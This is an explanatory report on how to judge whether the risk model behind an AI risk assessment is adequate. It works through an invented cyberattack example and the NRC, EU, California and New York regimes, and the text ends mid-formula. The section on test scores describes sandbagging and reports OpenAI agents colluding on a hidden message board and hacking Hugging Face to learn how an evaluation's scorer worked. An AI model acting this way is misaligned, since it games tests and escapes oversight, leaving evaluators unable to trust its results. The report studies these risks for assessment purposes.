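# Judging whether the model behind an AI risk assessment is adequate: estimating, stress-testing and disclosing model misspecification

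## What it means for a risk model to be inadequate, and who has to judge it

A risk assessment of an advanced AI system sets out the harms it could cause or help to cause, how likely they are and how severe they would be. The companies that build these systems write most of the assessments, and regulators and outside reviewers read them. Some assessments use only words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". Others give a probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a particular disaster. Nobody can check such a figure by counting cases, because these disasters are rare or have never happened. Analysts calculate it from assumptions about who might do harm, what they would need to succeed and how much the AI system would help them.

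*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that any estimate of a low-probability, high-stakes risk is conditional, because it holds only if the reasoning behind it suits the question. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability of the catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Because people make mistakes, the chance that even a careful argument contains a critical flaw may well be larger than one in a billion.

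### Risk models, AI models and adequacy

A risk model is the chain of assumptions and calculations that leads from an AI system's abilities to an estimate of the probability or size of harm, while an AI model is the trained system being assessed. Because the shared word causes confusion, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, uses the full term "risk model". The two can fail separately. A risk model can be badly wrong about what criminals will do with an AI model, even if the AI model behaves exactly as its developer's tests predicted. If an AI model is dangerous, its risk model can still be good, because it may correctly give a high probability of harm.

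Whether a risk model is adequate depends on its purpose. Ord and his co-authors call a representation adequate if it can "predict the relevant system features at the required precision". They avoid asking whether a theory or model is correct, since nearly all are false in some detail. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but useless for calculating electron orbitals. A climate model that gives only global averages may be adequate for a broad question about warming but not for one about the welfare of future generations, which depends on local temperature and rainfall.

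By the same test, an AI risk model is adequate if it predicts the features that matter for the decision as precisely as the decision requires. Misspecification is a fault in the model's structure that makes it inadequate for its question. The analysts may have left out a pathway to harm, treated two things as unrelated when one drives the other, or chosen a bad proxy, such as success in a hacking exercise as a stand-in for success against a company that is defending itself.

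### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A regulator is looking at a new AI model and worries about one harm, a cyberattack carried out with the AI model's help that causes more than $1 billion in damage within a year. The regulator's tolerance, the highest probability of this harm it accepts, is 1 in 1,000 a year. The developer submits a risk model with five inputs.

| Input | Value |
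|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 |
| Chance that the attackers get into the target's network | 0.1 |
| Chance that they spread to the systems that matter | 0.1 |
| Chance that they shut those systems down for long enough to do great damage | 0.01 |
| Chance that a successful attack costs more than $1 billion | 0.1 |

The risk model multiplies the inputs, so the chance that an attempt gets through all three steps is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Ten attempts a year then give one successful attack per thousand years on average, and one in ten successful attacks is costly enough to count. The result is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Strictly, this is an expected number of attacks, but at this size it is almost the same as the probability of at least one. The conditional estimate is a tenth of the tolerance, so on its face the AI model passes.

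In this example, if the true probability were 5 in 10,000, the risk model would be wrong by a factor of five but would still put the AI model on the correct side of the threshold, so it would be adequate for the regulator's decision. It would be inadequate if the true probability were 5 in 1,000. An insurer setting a premium from the same calculation would need much more precision, and could find the risk model inadequate even where the regulator found it adequate.

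Two further quantities follow from the definition. The chance of inadequacy is the probability that the risk model is not adequate for its question, and the harm probability if inadequate is the probability of the harm in that case. A short formula combines both with the conditional estimate. Estimating the chance of inadequacy first requires some idea of how a risk model can go wrong.

### Doubt about inputs, structure and scope

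The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has worked with this problem for decades. Reactor operators submit probabilistic risk assessments to the NRC, which estimate how often combinations of equipment failure and human error would damage a reactor core. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the NRC's instructions for handling uncertainty in those estimates. It first sets aside randomness, such as whether a given pump fails tonight, because the probabilities in the assessment already express it. It then divides the remaining uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, into three types.

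*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about input values, such as the failure rate of a valve or the chance of an operator error in a reactor assessment. These events are mostly rare, so data are scarce. Analysts give each input a probability distribution instead of a single value and carry the distributions through the calculation. In the cyberattack example, suppose the 0.01 for the last step came from two successes in 200 simulated attempts. With so few successes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even the top of that range gives a yearly probability of just under 4 in 10,000, which is still below the tolerance, so doubt about this one input would not change the decision.

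*Model uncertainty* is doubt about how to represent something when several approaches exist and none is clearly more correct than the others. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, engineers disagree about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave once they lose cooling. Analysts usually choose one approach, record the assumption and test how much the result changes under another.

In the cyberattack example, the matching doubt is whether the three chances should be multiplied. Multiplying them is right only if success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. Suppose that one attempt in ten comes from a highly skilled team, which always manages the first two steps and manages the third one time in ten, while other attackers fail at all three. Testers who measured each step separately, averaging over all attackers, would still find the values in the table,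 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. But the chance that an attempt succeeds would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, because the same team gets through every step. The yearly probability of the harm would rise to about 1 in 100, ten times the tolerance, even though no input had changed. This case is extreme, but the weakness is common. Jackson and colleagues point out that some risk models in the style of FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk, the most mature method for putting numbers on cyber risk) treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated, and so miss dependencies between the stages of an attack.

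*Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about what the analysts have left out. Some gaps are known: a plant's assessment may not cover earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down, and reactor assessments typically omit the effects of ageing and of how the operating company is organised. For a known gap, the analysts can extend the assessment or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item could not matter much. Neither remedy works for a gap that nobody has noticed, so the NRC relies on other protections there, such as safety margins.

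The risk model in the cyberattack example starts from human attackers who use the AI model as the developer offers it. It has no branch for thieves who copy the AI model and remove its safeguards, or for an AI agent that attacks without anyone directing it. Once a reviewer has identified these two pathways, someone can try to bound them, but it is harder to know how many others are missing. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can specify and bound most of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. If they are right, completeness is a bigger concern for AI than for reactors, and methods borrowed from reactors handle it least well.

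The borders between the types are not sharp. Drouin and colleagues concede that changing a parameter can amount to a small change in the form of a model, and leaving a pathway out gives the same answer as including it with a probability of zero. The division is still useful because each type calls for different work. Parameters need more data, structure needs rival approaches, and omissions need a search for missing pathways plus a margin for whatever the search does not find. Misspecification, as defined above, arises from structure and omissions, so collecting more data about the inputs will not fix it.

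### Faults of theory, model and calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and ask how likely each is to be sound. They thought the usual division between model and parameter uncertainty too crude for their purpose because it leaves out calculation errors and failures of the background theory, and tends to miss mistakes that the analysts do not know they have made.

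In their usage, theory means general background knowledge, including a field's accepted ways of working as well as formal theories like relativity. Their economic example is the efficient market hypothesis, which underlies the Black-Scholes model for pricing options. A theory is too general to yield a number by itself, so analysts derive a model from it for the case at hand, and one theory allows many models. To find the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for example, they might take Newton's mechanics as the theory, then decide whether the model needs to include the asteroid's inner structure, the Sun and the other planets.

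Much cyber risk modelling rests on an unstated background theory that people carry out attacks and that their skills and numbers change slowly. Jackson and colleagues note that the established cybersecurity frameworks were developed around human threats with fairly stable characteristics. Those frameworks do not treat AI systems as attackers in their own right, and they cannot keep up with abilities that grow quickly. The "10 attempts a year" in the example assumes that skilled human labour limits the number of attacks. If that theory fails, the problem goes beyond uncertainty about the input, because even a carefully compiled record of past attacks would be a poor guide to the coming year.

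A fault in the model is more local. The analysts may have the right general picture of attackers but still break the attack into the wrong steps, or multiply the steps' probabilities as if they were independent when they are not, as in the case of the skilled team.

Simple calculation errors can also make an assessment wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. A bug in Java's standard search routine went unnoticed through nine years of wide use because it appeared only in searches of very large lists. In the cyberattack example, suppose that the source for the first input recorded 10 attempts a *month* and an analyst entered 10 a year. Correcting the error raises the result from 1 in 10,000 a year to 12 in 10,000, and the AI model no longer meets the tolerance. The assessment would have led to the wrong decision even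 if its theory was sound and its steps were well chosen.

The two classifications overlap but don't match, so a reviewer does better using both than either alone. The NRC's scheme classifies what an analyst is uncertain about in a risk model, while Ord and colleagues classify the places where an argument can fail, including places nobody doubts. A missing pathway is a completeness problem under the NRC's scheme. For Ord and colleagues, it could be a fault of the model, if the analysts simply forgot it, or of the theory, if their whole picture of attackers ruled it out. Ord and colleagues' "model" class also includes parameter errors. An arithmetic mistake doesn't fit naturally into any of the NRC's three types.

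### Who has to judge

The people who write a risk assessment cannot settle for themselves whether its model is adequate, and the reason is logical. An argument can allow for the failure of one of its parts, for example by giving two independent grounds for the same step. But as Ord and colleagues observe, no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed. Assessing that possibility takes a further argument about the first one. The writers may offer that argument, but they are badly placed to judge their own blind spots.

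In nuclear regulation, the plant operator identifies the uncertainties and deals with them, the industry's technical standard requires a peer review, and NRC staff then decide whether the operator has treated the uncertainties acceptably. Operators can also use what Drouin and colleagues call consensus models, which have a published basis, have passed peer review and are widely adopted by the relevant parties. An operator who uses one largely avoids arguing again about that part of the risk model's structure.

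AI regulation has some of these pieces. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that an AI model belongs to the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The details are in a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts led its drafting, on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

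Three of the Code's measures bear directly on risk models:

- Under Measure 3.3, signatories conduct "systemic risk modelling" for each risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's glossary describes this as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise.
- Under Measure 3.4, they estimate the probability and severity of the harm, again with state-of-the-art methods. The estimate may be qualitative, and one of the Code's own examples is a score of "moderate" or "critical". A company can therefore comply without giving a number.
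- Under Measure 4.1, they set their own criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the limits of the assessment, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments is among the Code's examples.

The last of these comes closest to a duty to allow for an inadequate risk model, though the Code does not specify how large the margin should be. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art methods, and its glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Jackson and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that the Code leaves the phrase undefined. But the Code names no risk modelling method that would qualify, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among researchers on what the state of the art is. They compare two leading proposals, one that estimates risk scenario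 by scenario and one that uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. Neither is a consensus model in the nuclear sense.

The Code makes the company responsible for the assessment. Independent outsiders must normally take part in the evaluations, but these test the AI model, not the risk model. Signatories must also make someone responsible for providing assurance that the company's risk assessment processes are adequate, with outside help "as appropriate". The result then goes to the EU's AI Office.

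The American state laws require less modelling. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, have applied since 1 January 2026. They fall mostly on developers that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations and whose yearly revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. These developers must each have a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", how they use third parties to assess those risks, and how they review the assessments before releasing a model. The law does not require them to estimate a probability or use a particular method.

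The definition of catastrophic risk in California's act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, the same figure as in the invented example, or that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But the act counts a cyberattack only if the AI model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack that people direct with an AI model's help may fall outside it. The EU's Code covers that case, because its list of systemic risks includes making it much easier for malicious actors to mount large cyberattacks.

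The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds for size and computing power. Its wording is slightly stricter in one place, where it requires the developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds and assessments. The act also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

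None of the three regimes sets a tolerance like the 1 in 1,000 in the example, and none expressly requires a public body to decide whether a company's risk model is adequate. A developer in California or New York could submit something as thin as the five-input calculation above, or nothing numerical at all, without obviously breaking the rules on assessment. A bill recorded by the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May 2026 would go further by having the new office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would then have to decide what level is unreasonable, and it could hardly do so without taking a view on the risk models behind the companies' own answers.

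## Listing the assumptions an AI risk assessment rests on

Readers need to know what a company's risk model assumes before they can judge it. Some assumptions are visible as inputs, like the 10 attempts a year in the cyberattack example. Others come from how analysts build the risk model, and a reader who sees only the final probability cannot find them. Following how one risk model is built from start to finish reveals most of them.

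### How analysts build a risk model from scenarios

The scenario-by-scenario method, one of the two leading proposals for AI, comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes its six steps. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies them to cyberattacks.

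To choose scenarios, the analysts describe each attack by its attacker, target and method. They rank attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Standard lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, which is far too many. The analysts drop combinations that are unrealistic, historically rare or near-duplicates, and those where they expect AI to make little difference. This leaves nine scenarios in the cyber report, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states.

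**Setting the structure.** Each scenario has four factors, and the expected loss per year is their product:

*number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

To estimate the chance of success, the analysts split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour with 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access and moving between machines. An attempt fails if any required step fails. Where attackers can complete a step in several ways, the analysts calculate the chance that at least one works. If there are two independent ways and each works one time in ten, that chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19. The invented cyberattack example has the same structure with fewer parts.

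The analysts first estimate the factors for a baseline world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They use incident records, police and security-company data, and past cases, and an outside expert reviews each scenario. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one expert was checking, and he objected to all three. This shows that he read closely, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

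The cyber report takes its evidence about the AI model from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. For each factor, the analysts choose one benchmark, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick five.

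**Linking test scores to attack steps.** For each of the five tasks, experts estimate what value the factor would take if that were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve and attackers had full access to the model. The estimates form a curve relating benchmark performance to the factor, such as the chance of getting into a network. The distance between the curve and the baseline is the uplift, the increase in an attacker's success or reach that comes from using an AI system. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each made 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model answered in the role of five invented experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected much larger increases in risk.

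The last step combines the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions, the spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are about the *average* yearly loss.

The average loss does not show how bad an unlucky year could be, which matters to a regulator worried about a single disaster. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion both average $10 million, but only the second could cause a loss above $1 billion. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total risk where rare, extreme losses matter a lot, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

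The cyber report's loss estimates were higher with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. They were lower for espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the lopsided baseline ranges, which pulled the average down. So part of the apparent fall in risk came from the shape of the ranges, not from attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the report's exact numbers for decisions.

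### Starting from a threshold or from the AI system

The second leading proposal works backwards from an outcome that society should not tolerate. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) split a statement such as "AI shifts attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope" into measurable variables. Each variable becomes a node in a Bayesian network and has a few possible states. In their phishing example, one node represents AI-driven growth in the number of attacks. The probabilities of its four states depend on factors such as how easily attackers can get AI tools and how well current methods detect phishing. When an analyst enters new evidence at one node, software recalculates the probabilities at the others. The analyst can also set the final node to "intolerable" and see which conditions would most likely have led to it.

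Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to compute their scenarios, but it follows one kind of attack from the first attempt to the damage. The threshold network covers the conditions surrounding many attacks, including defences, and can show how protective measures and AI abilities affect the same outcome.

In a Bayesian network, a node that depends on three others with four states each needs 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, separate sets of probabilities, and one that depends on five needs 1,024. There will be data for hardly any of those combinations. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

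In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) begin with the AI system. Assessors review its abilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and what its setting allows it to do. They ask what harm each could lead to, alone or in combination, and trace possible harms back to the features that would enable them. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, because there is no record of past failures to support precise figures, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

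Such a survey is more likely to find the two pathways missing from the cyberattack example, thieves who copy the AI model and an AI agent that attacks undirected, because assessors ask what the AI system could do before they ask what criminals usually do. However, Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming, and the estimates are coarse. A band from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, for example, would not show whether the risk is above or below the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. Assessors can combine the methods by using a broad survey to list the pathways and more detailed methods to estimate the ones that might determine the assessment's conclusion.

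### Missing scenarios and linked inputs

Nobody can model everything, so analysts using any of these methods have to choose what to leave out. Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' report on open problems thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on total risk, because the chosen scenarios cover a fraction of the possible ones. A lower bound can show that an AI model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. Read as a lower bound, the conditional estimate in the cyberattack example means "at least 1 in 10,000 a year", and the regulator can't tell from it whether the true figure is under 1 in 1,000.

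Networks of this kind normally include a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome happens by a route the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every route. In the earlier example of two ways into a network, a leak of 0.05 would raise the chance of getting in from 0.19 to 0.23. Choosing a value for the leak is hard because, by definition, nobody has studied the missing routes.

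Their scenarios also lean towards attacks that were common in the past and leave out new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. They argued in December 2025 that this might be justified for the following 12 months, because novel attacks would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk in that period. That was reasonable, but a reviewer who sees the same nine scenarios in 2027 should check whether the assumption still holds.

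Adding detail does not necessarily improve an assessment. An expert who estimates a state's chance of breaking into a network can allow for unfamiliar methods without naming them. When analysts split that estimate into specific methods, they tend to leave out the unfamiliar ones.

Links between inputs are harder to see than missing scenarios. Jackson and colleagues write in the workshop report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified because abilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. The number of pairs that might be linked grows faster than the number of inputs, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten.

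The cyber report avoids the crudest form of this mistake by having its experts estimate the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. In the skilled-team example, where the team always gets through the first two steps, these conditional estimates would give the correct answer, 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100.

The method also leaves out other links, such as the one between the number of attackers and their chance of success. More criminals will probably try an attack that AI has made easier. Such links can change the average result. If each of the five inputs in the cyberattack example is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its stated value, the average stays at 1 in 10,000 when the inputs vary independently, but rises to 3.8 in 10,000 when they are all high together or all low together.

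Treating steps as independent when they tend to succeed or fail together makes the risk estimate too low if an attacker needs every step, and too high if any one of several routes is enough. For example, two routes that each have a 10% chance of working give the attacker a 19% chance of success if they are independent, but only 10% if they always succeed or fail together. A reviewer therefore has to check how the steps connect before deciding whether an independence assumption makes the estimate too high or too low.

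### Test scores as evidence of ability

A benchmark score is used as a proxy for how much an AI model could help a real attacker, and it can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger if the test is easier than the real task, for instance because nobody is defending the network, and understates it if the testers did not bring out everything the model can do. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on ability, because failing to demonstrate an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Simple tests also leave out the other tools that determined attackers combine with a model's output.

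Sometimes the benchmark does not measure the relevant skill. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), but the cyber report uses them for social engineering steps and relies on the experts to extrapolate from one skill to another. It is hard to say in general whether this raises or lowers the estimate, so each input needs its own argument.

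Benchmarks also have a ceiling. The cyber report's highest setting is an AI model that can reliably solve all the tasks. A much stronger AI model would get the same estimate, so the risk model's estimates are likely to be too low for the AI models that matter most. The setting for "current" AI is also old. It uses scores from October 2025, the highest of which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

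Another assumption is that AI models behave the same way in a test as elsewhere. Testers may fail to draw out an ability, or an AI model may deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect either problem to cause underestimates across all their risk models at once. They think this uncertainty would outweigh any other parameter if analysts represented it explicitly. All nine cyber scenarios draw on the same two benchmarks, so adding more scenarios of the same kind would not average out the error.

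The assumption that AI agents are isolated during testing can fail. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. The investigators' report, as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, said the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked.

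Behaviour directed at the test makes a score weaker evidence and can bias the estimate in either direction, because cheating raises the score and sandbagging lowers it. One incident cannot show how often AI models recognise a test, or how much their scores change when they do. The workshop report lists awareness of evaluation among participants' concerns but does not measure it.

### Defenders who adapt and a baseline that disappears

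The cyber report models in detail how attackers might use AI but assumes that defences stay the same. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If companies do improve their defences, the estimate will be too high. The report also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model's dangerous abilities, because people still find ways around developers' safeguards. This also makes the estimate too high wherever the safeguards work. Murray and colleagues suggest correcting for this by multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the cyberattack example, a chance of one half would cut the result from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

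These upward errors weaken the claim that the sum over nine scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk, because that claim holds only if the nine estimates are not too high.

A risk model can also go wrong by assuming that attackers' methods stay the same. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. A risk model that still required the encryption step would count some successful attacks as failures. Analysts could model how attackers and defenders respond to each other over time, but that adds many uncertain parameters. They could instead keep risk models simple and replace them often. Workshop participants doubted that the people building risk models and AI evaluations have the resources to keep up.

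The baseline also becomes harder to estimate as AI spreads. Most of the cyber report's baseline figures come from a period before attackers used AI widely, but later records will include AI-assisted attacks. Jackson and colleagues' paper on thresholds describes two cases from 2025 that the AI developer Anthropic reported. A criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Later, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Records that include such attacks no longer show what attackers do without AI, and workshop participants thought that measuring uplift might then require experiments with recruited volunteers.

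Suppose that attackers without AI would make 6 serious attempts a year, that existing AI tools have already raised the number to 10, and that a new AI model will raise it to 12. The new model adds a fifth to the recorded 10, but the resulting 12 is double the number without AI. An analyst who treats the records as an AI-free baseline will therefore report too little uplift. The analyst could also overestimate the number of attempts. If an experiment shows that AI doubles attempts, and the analyst applies that doubling to the recorded 10, the answer is 20 instead of 12.

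Jackson and colleagues found that most developers' safety frameworks compare a new AI model with existing AI models, rather than with what people could do without AI, so the baseline shifts with each release. If each release raised the risk by 10% over the last, ten releases would multiply it by about 2.6, even though no single comparison would show an increase of more than 10%. The regulator in the cyberattack example avoids this problem because its tolerance applies to the total probability of the harm, regardless of the increase since the last release.

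### An assumption register for the cyberattack example

Wisakanto and colleagues point out that many current methods do not systematically document their assumptions. Participants in the 2026 workshop favoured a tracking system that lists the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it. The register below does this for the cyberattack example. It also gives the direction of bias (which way the estimate is wrong if the assumption fails) and an event that would trigger a review. The evidence is invented, like the rest of the example.

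| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Direction of bias | Event that would trigger review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people attack, using the AI model as the developer offers it | None for stolen copies; a few supervised tests of agents | Low | Too low | Someone steals the AI model, or an AI agent attacks an outside system undirected |
| Attackers make about 10 serious attempts a year | Incident records, mostly from before attackers used AI widely | Low | Too low | Seven or more attempts in one quarter |
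| The chances of the three steps can be multiplied | Testers measured each step separately, averaging over all attackers | Low | Too low | Any complete success in 200 full-length exercises |
| Test results predict success against a defended company | Two successes in 200 simulated attempts at the last step | Medium | Unclear: no live defenders, but perhaps not the AI model's best effort | Better testing methods change the success rate, or the AI model shows signs of recognising the test |
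| Companies' defences stay as they are | A survey of large companies last year | Medium | Too high if defences improve; too low if attackers find ways around them | A major new defence comes into wide use, or a new type of attack defeats the usual ones |

Two of the triggers have numerical thresholds, so that nobody has to argue later about whether they were met. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of 10 a year, a quarter with seven or more should occur only about once in 70 quarters. Such a quarter would justify rechecking the input but would not prove it wrong, since real attacks often come in waves.

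The full-length exercises directly test whether the probabilities of the three steps can be multiplied. If the chance of getting through all three steps is 1 in 10,000, then 200 exercises have only a 2% chance of producing a complete success. If the true chance is 1 in 100, as in the case of the skilled team, they have about an 87% chance of producing at least one. The test works only if the testers resemble the real mix of attackers. A team of only experts would set off the trigger too easily, and a team with no experts might never set it off.

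The net bias depends on the size of each assumption's effect, not on how many rows point in each direction. In the skilled team's case, the third assumption alone makes the estimate a hundred times too low, while somewhat better defences might only halve the true risk. A reviewer should start with the assumptions that have weak evidence and a large possible effect. Recalculating the result under different assumptions can identify them.

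Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence should prompt a review and that a fixed schedule was not enough. Their examples included the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, new test results and the failure of a core assumption. A yearly review could come months too late when AI is advancing quickly and waste effort when little has changed.

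Somebody also has to watch for each trigger. The developer in the example could run the full-length exercises and check its own usage logs for signs of misuse, but it might never learn how many serious attacks took place in a quarter. Security companies and the police see some of those attacks, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Each entry in the register should therefore also name who receives the relevant information and who can reopen the assessment when the trigger occurs. The developer should not be the only one who can reopen the assessment, because doing so could delay its own product.

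## Adding the chance of inadequacy to the reported estimate

An assumption register shows where a risk model is weak, but it leaves the conditional estimate unchanged. In the cyberattack example, the register rates three of the five assumptions as low confidence, yet the assessment still reports a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Ord and colleagues offer a formula for including this doubt in the estimate.

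### The formula and its four terms

Call the harm X, and let A stand for the risk model being adequate. If the harm happens, it happens either when the risk model is adequate or when it is not. The two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up to the total:

*P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)*

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Rewriting both terms this way gives the formula, where the upright bar means "given":

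*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

P(X | A) is the conditional estimate, the only term that a typical assessment supplies. P(not A) is the chance of inadequacy, so if it is 10%, P(A) is 90%. P(X | not A) is the probability of harm if the model is inadequate. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so people can dispute only the values they put into it.

Suppose the argument in Ord and colleagues' one-in-a-billion report has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The formula's second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the first adds almost nothing. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be roughly 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. On the same assumptions, the risk would still be one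 in a million even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible.

The correction matters only when the reported probability is small and the stakes are high. Adding 1 in 100,000 doubles a reported risk of 1 in 100,000 but raises a reported risk of 10% only to 10.001%. An extra one in a million chance is worth studying if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

### The cyberattack example, forwards and backwards

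Suppose the regulator puts the chance that the model is inadequate at 10%, and the probability of harm if it is inadequate at 2% a year. Both figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

The 2% is the average yearly probability across the ways the risk model could be wrong. For instance, there might be an 8% chance that the attack steps are linked as in the skilled-team case, which would make the yearly probability 1%. There might be a further 2% chance that the risk model lacks an important pathway, such as AI agents attacking without anyone directing them, and that the true yearly probability is 6%. Weighting these two probabilities by the chance of each fault gives (8 × 1% + 2 × 6%) ÷ 10, or 2%.

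The formula then gives:

*0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00009 + 0.002 = 0.00209*

This is about 2 in 1,000, or twice the tolerance, although the conditional estimate was a tenth of the tolerance. The second term supplies 96% of the total, so even if the developer refined the five inputs until the conditional estimate fell to zero, the total would still be 0.002.

The regulator can also run the calculation backwards and ask how small the chance of inadequacy would have to be for the AI model to pass. Setting the total equal to the tolerance and rearranging gives:

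*highest acceptable chance of inadequacy = (tolerance − conditional estimate) ÷ (harm probability if inadequate − conditional estimate)*

With the figures above, this is 0.0009 ÷ 0.0199, or about 4.5%. The backward version is often easier to use because the regulator only needs to judge whether the chance of inadequacy is above or below this limit. The limit changes considerably with the probability of harm if the model is inadequate.

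| Harm probability if inadequate (per year) | Highest acceptable chance of inadequacy |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.09% |

The developer can therefore bring the total down by producing evidence that the risk model is adequate, such as the full-length exercises in the register, or by adding protections that work even if the risk model is wrong. For example, being able to cut off all access within hours of the first sign of serious misuse might lower the probability of harm if the risk model is inadequate, even if nobody knew in advance which assumption would fail. Cutting off access would not help against thieves who already had a copy of the AI model.

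### Assuming the worst if the risk model is wrong

The bottom row of the table avoids the hardest question by assuming that harm is certain whenever the risk model is inadequate. Setting P(X | not A) to 1 gives a ceiling on the probability of harm. With *y* for the conditional estimate and *x* for the chance of inadequacy, it is:

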